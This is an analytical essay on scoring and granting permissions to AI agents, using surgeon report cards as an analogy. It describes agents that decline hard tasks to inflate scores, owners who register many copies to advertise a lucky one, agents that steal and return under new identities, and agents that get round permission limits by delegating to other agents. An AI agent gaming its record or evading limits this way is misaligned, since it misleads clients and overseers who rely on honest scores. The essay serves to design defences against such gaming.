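In one numerical example, half of the surgeons are good, and avoidance improves a bad surgeon's results by twice as much as a good one's. Scores run from 0 to 1, surgeons start at about 0.64, and the hot seat covers scores below about 0.2. The rule closes 42% of the gap between no evaluation and an ideal system in which the regulator knows each surgeon's type and controls whom they treat. It closes 64% in another example, where bad surgeons are so much weaker that, even with avoidance, their results look worse than those of good surgeons who take everyone. Fong chose these numbers as illustrations rather than estimating them from data.

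Some of the model's assumptions fit AI agents better than others.

| Fong's assumption | Does it hold for AI agents? |
|---|---|
| Experts know their own ability | Partly: models are poor judges of it, but developers can measure it |
| The scorer can't see avoidance | Often not, because the scorer can log every offer |
| Avoidance helps weak experts' results more | Yes in the worked example: dropping all hard tasks adds 16.2 points to B's score and 7.8 to A's |
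| Avoidance costs the expert something | Yes in a marketplace, where the agent loses income, but perhaps not inside a company |
| Good experts put patients first | Doubtful, because owners profit from a high score |
| Ability doesn't change | No, because a new model or prompt can change it overnight |
| Dismissal is permanent | Only if the owner can't return under a new name |
| Money plays no part | No, because clients can pay more for hard tasks or require a deposit |

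The assumption that patients benefit when weak surgeons avoid cases also needs checking. In the worked example, it holds if A takes over the tasks B declines, because A would complete more of them. If nobody takes them over, clients lose the 99 successes B would have had, though they may still be better off if a failed attempt does more harm than leaving the task undone. The scorer should therefore check the log for what happened to declined tasks before trying to reduce refusals.

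Tenure doesn't suit agents, because a developer can replace the model behind a trusted name. AWS tests every new version before release and blocks it if it makes even one unauthorized tool call in tests designed to trick it.

Fong's argument for giving the benefit of the doubt is more useful, though it conflicts with AWS's rule of promoting slowly and demoting immediately. An agent that could lose its tier after a few ordinary failures has a strong reason to decline hard tasks. But Fong's model doesn't include disasters, and an agent with full access could cause one in a single action. A reasonable compromise is to demote an agent immediately for a safety breach, such as trying to use a forbidden tool, and only gradually for ordinary failures.

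Fong also considers surgeons who can improve. For them, the best rule is a fixed-length mentoring period during which results don't count. A company could do the same with a new agent or a new version. If a person checked all of its work for the first month and none of it affected the score, the agent would have less reason to avoid hard tasks, and the developer would learn where it fails.

### Agents that can start again under a new name

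Losing a license matters less to an expert who can easily get another. *Tempting the Agent*, from October 2026, models an agent that can steal from its clients and then return with a new identity. Let $v$ be the value of the work that clients entrust to the agent in one period. Ignoring the costs of doing the work and of tying up a deposit, the agent's immediate payoffs are

$$\text{honest} = f v, \qquad \text{dishonest} = (\theta - \kappa)\,v - R$$

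Here $f$ is the agent's fee, $\theta$ is the amount it could steal, and $\kappa$ is the deposit it would forfeit, all as shares of the value. $R$ is the cost of starting again.

Suppose the fee is 10% of the work's value, the agent could steal 60%, starting again costs $2,000, and there is no deposit. With $1,000 of work, the agent would earn $100 honestly but lose $1,400 by stealing. With $10,000 of work, it would earn $1,000 honestly or $4,000 by stealing, so it stays honest only if its current reputation would bring in at least $3,000 more in future income than a fresh start.

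A better record attracts more work, which makes the reputation more valuable but also increases what the agent can steal. A promotion can have the same effect, since more autonomy often means access to more money. A deposit of 40% would reduce the $4,000 to nothing. But deposits also make honest work less profitable, because the agent can't use that money for anything else.

An owner can also exploit new identities without stealing anything. Suppose B's owner registers ten copies of it under different names and has each attempt 20 hard tasks that it can't choose. If each copy's true success rate is 40%, there is a 44% chance that at least one succeeds on 12 or more. The owner can then shut down the others and advertise that copy's score of 60% or higher. To prevent this, the scorer has to link every agent to its owner and count the results of all the copies.

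### Scoring an agent or a pool of agents

A scorer could go further and give all of an owner's agents a single score. New York's report cards offer some evidence on this, because the state published results for hospitals about a year before *Newsday* published them for surgeons. Zhang (2011), in *Are Two Report Cards Better than One?*, studied whether hospitals assigned riskier patients to their better surgeons. The 10,282 bypass patients in the study had arrived at an emergency department with a heart attack between 1986 and 1993, so they had little say in who operated on them.

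Across the state, neither kind of report card had a clear effect. In Manhattan and Brooklyn, risky patients got better surgeons after the hospital report cards came out. Their surgeons' adjusted death rate fell by about 0.2 percentage points relative to that of other patients' surgeons. This gain disappeared after the surgeon report cards came out. A hospital with a single score benefits when its best surgeon takes the hardest cases, but a surgeon with a personal score may refuse them.

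This is weak evidence, since the effect appeared in only one area and was smaller and less certain when Zhang compared only teaching hospitals. Zhang suggests that hospitals in that area responded more because they faced more competition. If so, agents in a crowded marketplace might respond strongly too.

The worked example shows why a shared score could help clients. Suppose one company owns both A and B and receives 2,000 tasks, 1,400 of them routine and 600 hard.

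| | A's success rate | B's success rate | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent takes half of each kind | 88.2% | 77.8% | 83.0% |
| A takes all 600 hard tasks and 400 routine ones; B takes 1,000 routine ones | 80.4% | 94.0% | 87.2% |

The second arrangement produces 84 more successes, but it makes A look worse and B look better. If permissions depend on individual raw scores, A loses freedom because it took the hard work. Adjusting for difficulty would protect A, but only as far as the difficulty labels are accurate. With a shared score, the company gains by giving each task to the agent that does it best.

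A pool as a whole can still turn away hard tasks, so the scorer has to log every offer the company receives. A shared score can also hide a weak agent, so the permission should apply to the pool together with the system that assigns its tasks, and B should lose it if the company rents B out alone. The company can keep private records on each agent to decide which agent gets which task.

### Limiting permissions to the kinds of task tested

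Permissions can also be set separately for each skill. In *The Agentic Company OS*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) give the example of a sales agent that decides on its own which potential customers are worth pursuing but can only draft its side of a contract negotiation. They propose four levels: an agent drafts without acting, acts with approval, acts alone with some of its work checked, or acts freely with audits afterward. Only a person can raise a level, though software may lower one after a serious decline. Larsen and Moghaddam leave open how results should otherwise affect the levels.

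This approach lets a client use B safely without determining how good it is at hard tasks. B accepted all 700 routine tasks and succeeded on 94% of them, with an interval of 92 to 96%. Because it didn't choose among them, a client who is satisfied with that rate can let it do routine work alone. The client could also let B work alone on the hard tasks it accepts, if a 70% success rate is good enough. That second permission must end if B is no longer allowed to refuse tasks.

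Agents could evade such limits by delegating to each other. If B isn't allowed to issue refunds, it might ask an agent that is. AWS prevents this by giving a delegated action the lowest tier of any agent in the chain.

### Weighting by stakes

An agent can build a good record on low-stakes tasks and then use it to get access to high-stakes ones. Suppose an agent makes 95 payments of $10 without an error and 5 payments of $10,000, of which 2 go to the wrong account. Its success rate is 98% by number of payments but only 61% by value. Sato gives more weight to long sessions than to short ones, but length is a poor measure of stakes, since a disastrous payment may take only one step.

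Weighting each result by its value has drawbacks of its own. The weighted score in this example depends almost entirely on five payments, so it is about as uncertain as a score based on five results. It also gives the agent a stronger reason to avoid expensive tasks, because failing one lowers its score so much.

A better approach is to estimate the failure rate for each kind of task and then compare the expected loss with the cost of checking. If a failure loses $D$ and a check costs $c$ and catches every failure, the agent should work unchecked only when

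$$(1-p)\,D < c$$

where $p$ is its chance of success. With a $20 check, the limits for A and B are as follows.

| | Failure rate | Largest loss at which unchecked work makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| A, routine tasks | 4% | $500 |
| A, hard tasks | 30% | $67 |
| B, routine tasks | 6% | $333 |
| B, all hard tasks | 60% | $33 |

A client who used only B's overall score of 93.0% would set the limit at about $286 for every task. If the client then assigned B hard tasks that it could not refuse, that limit would be more than eight times too high. Even A, the better agent, should have separate limits for routine and hard work.

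These estimates need results from tasks with similar stakes. An agent may handle a $10,000 payment differently from a $10 one, and anyone trying to deceive it may also act differently when more money is involved. As with irreversible tasks, the scorer can collect these results while a person still approves each action.

Some actions are so rare, or so harmful when they go wrong, that there may never be enough results to justify letting an agent take them on its own. Larsen and Moghaddam would keep legal commitments, large refunds and hiring decisions under human control, however good the agent's record is on other tasks.
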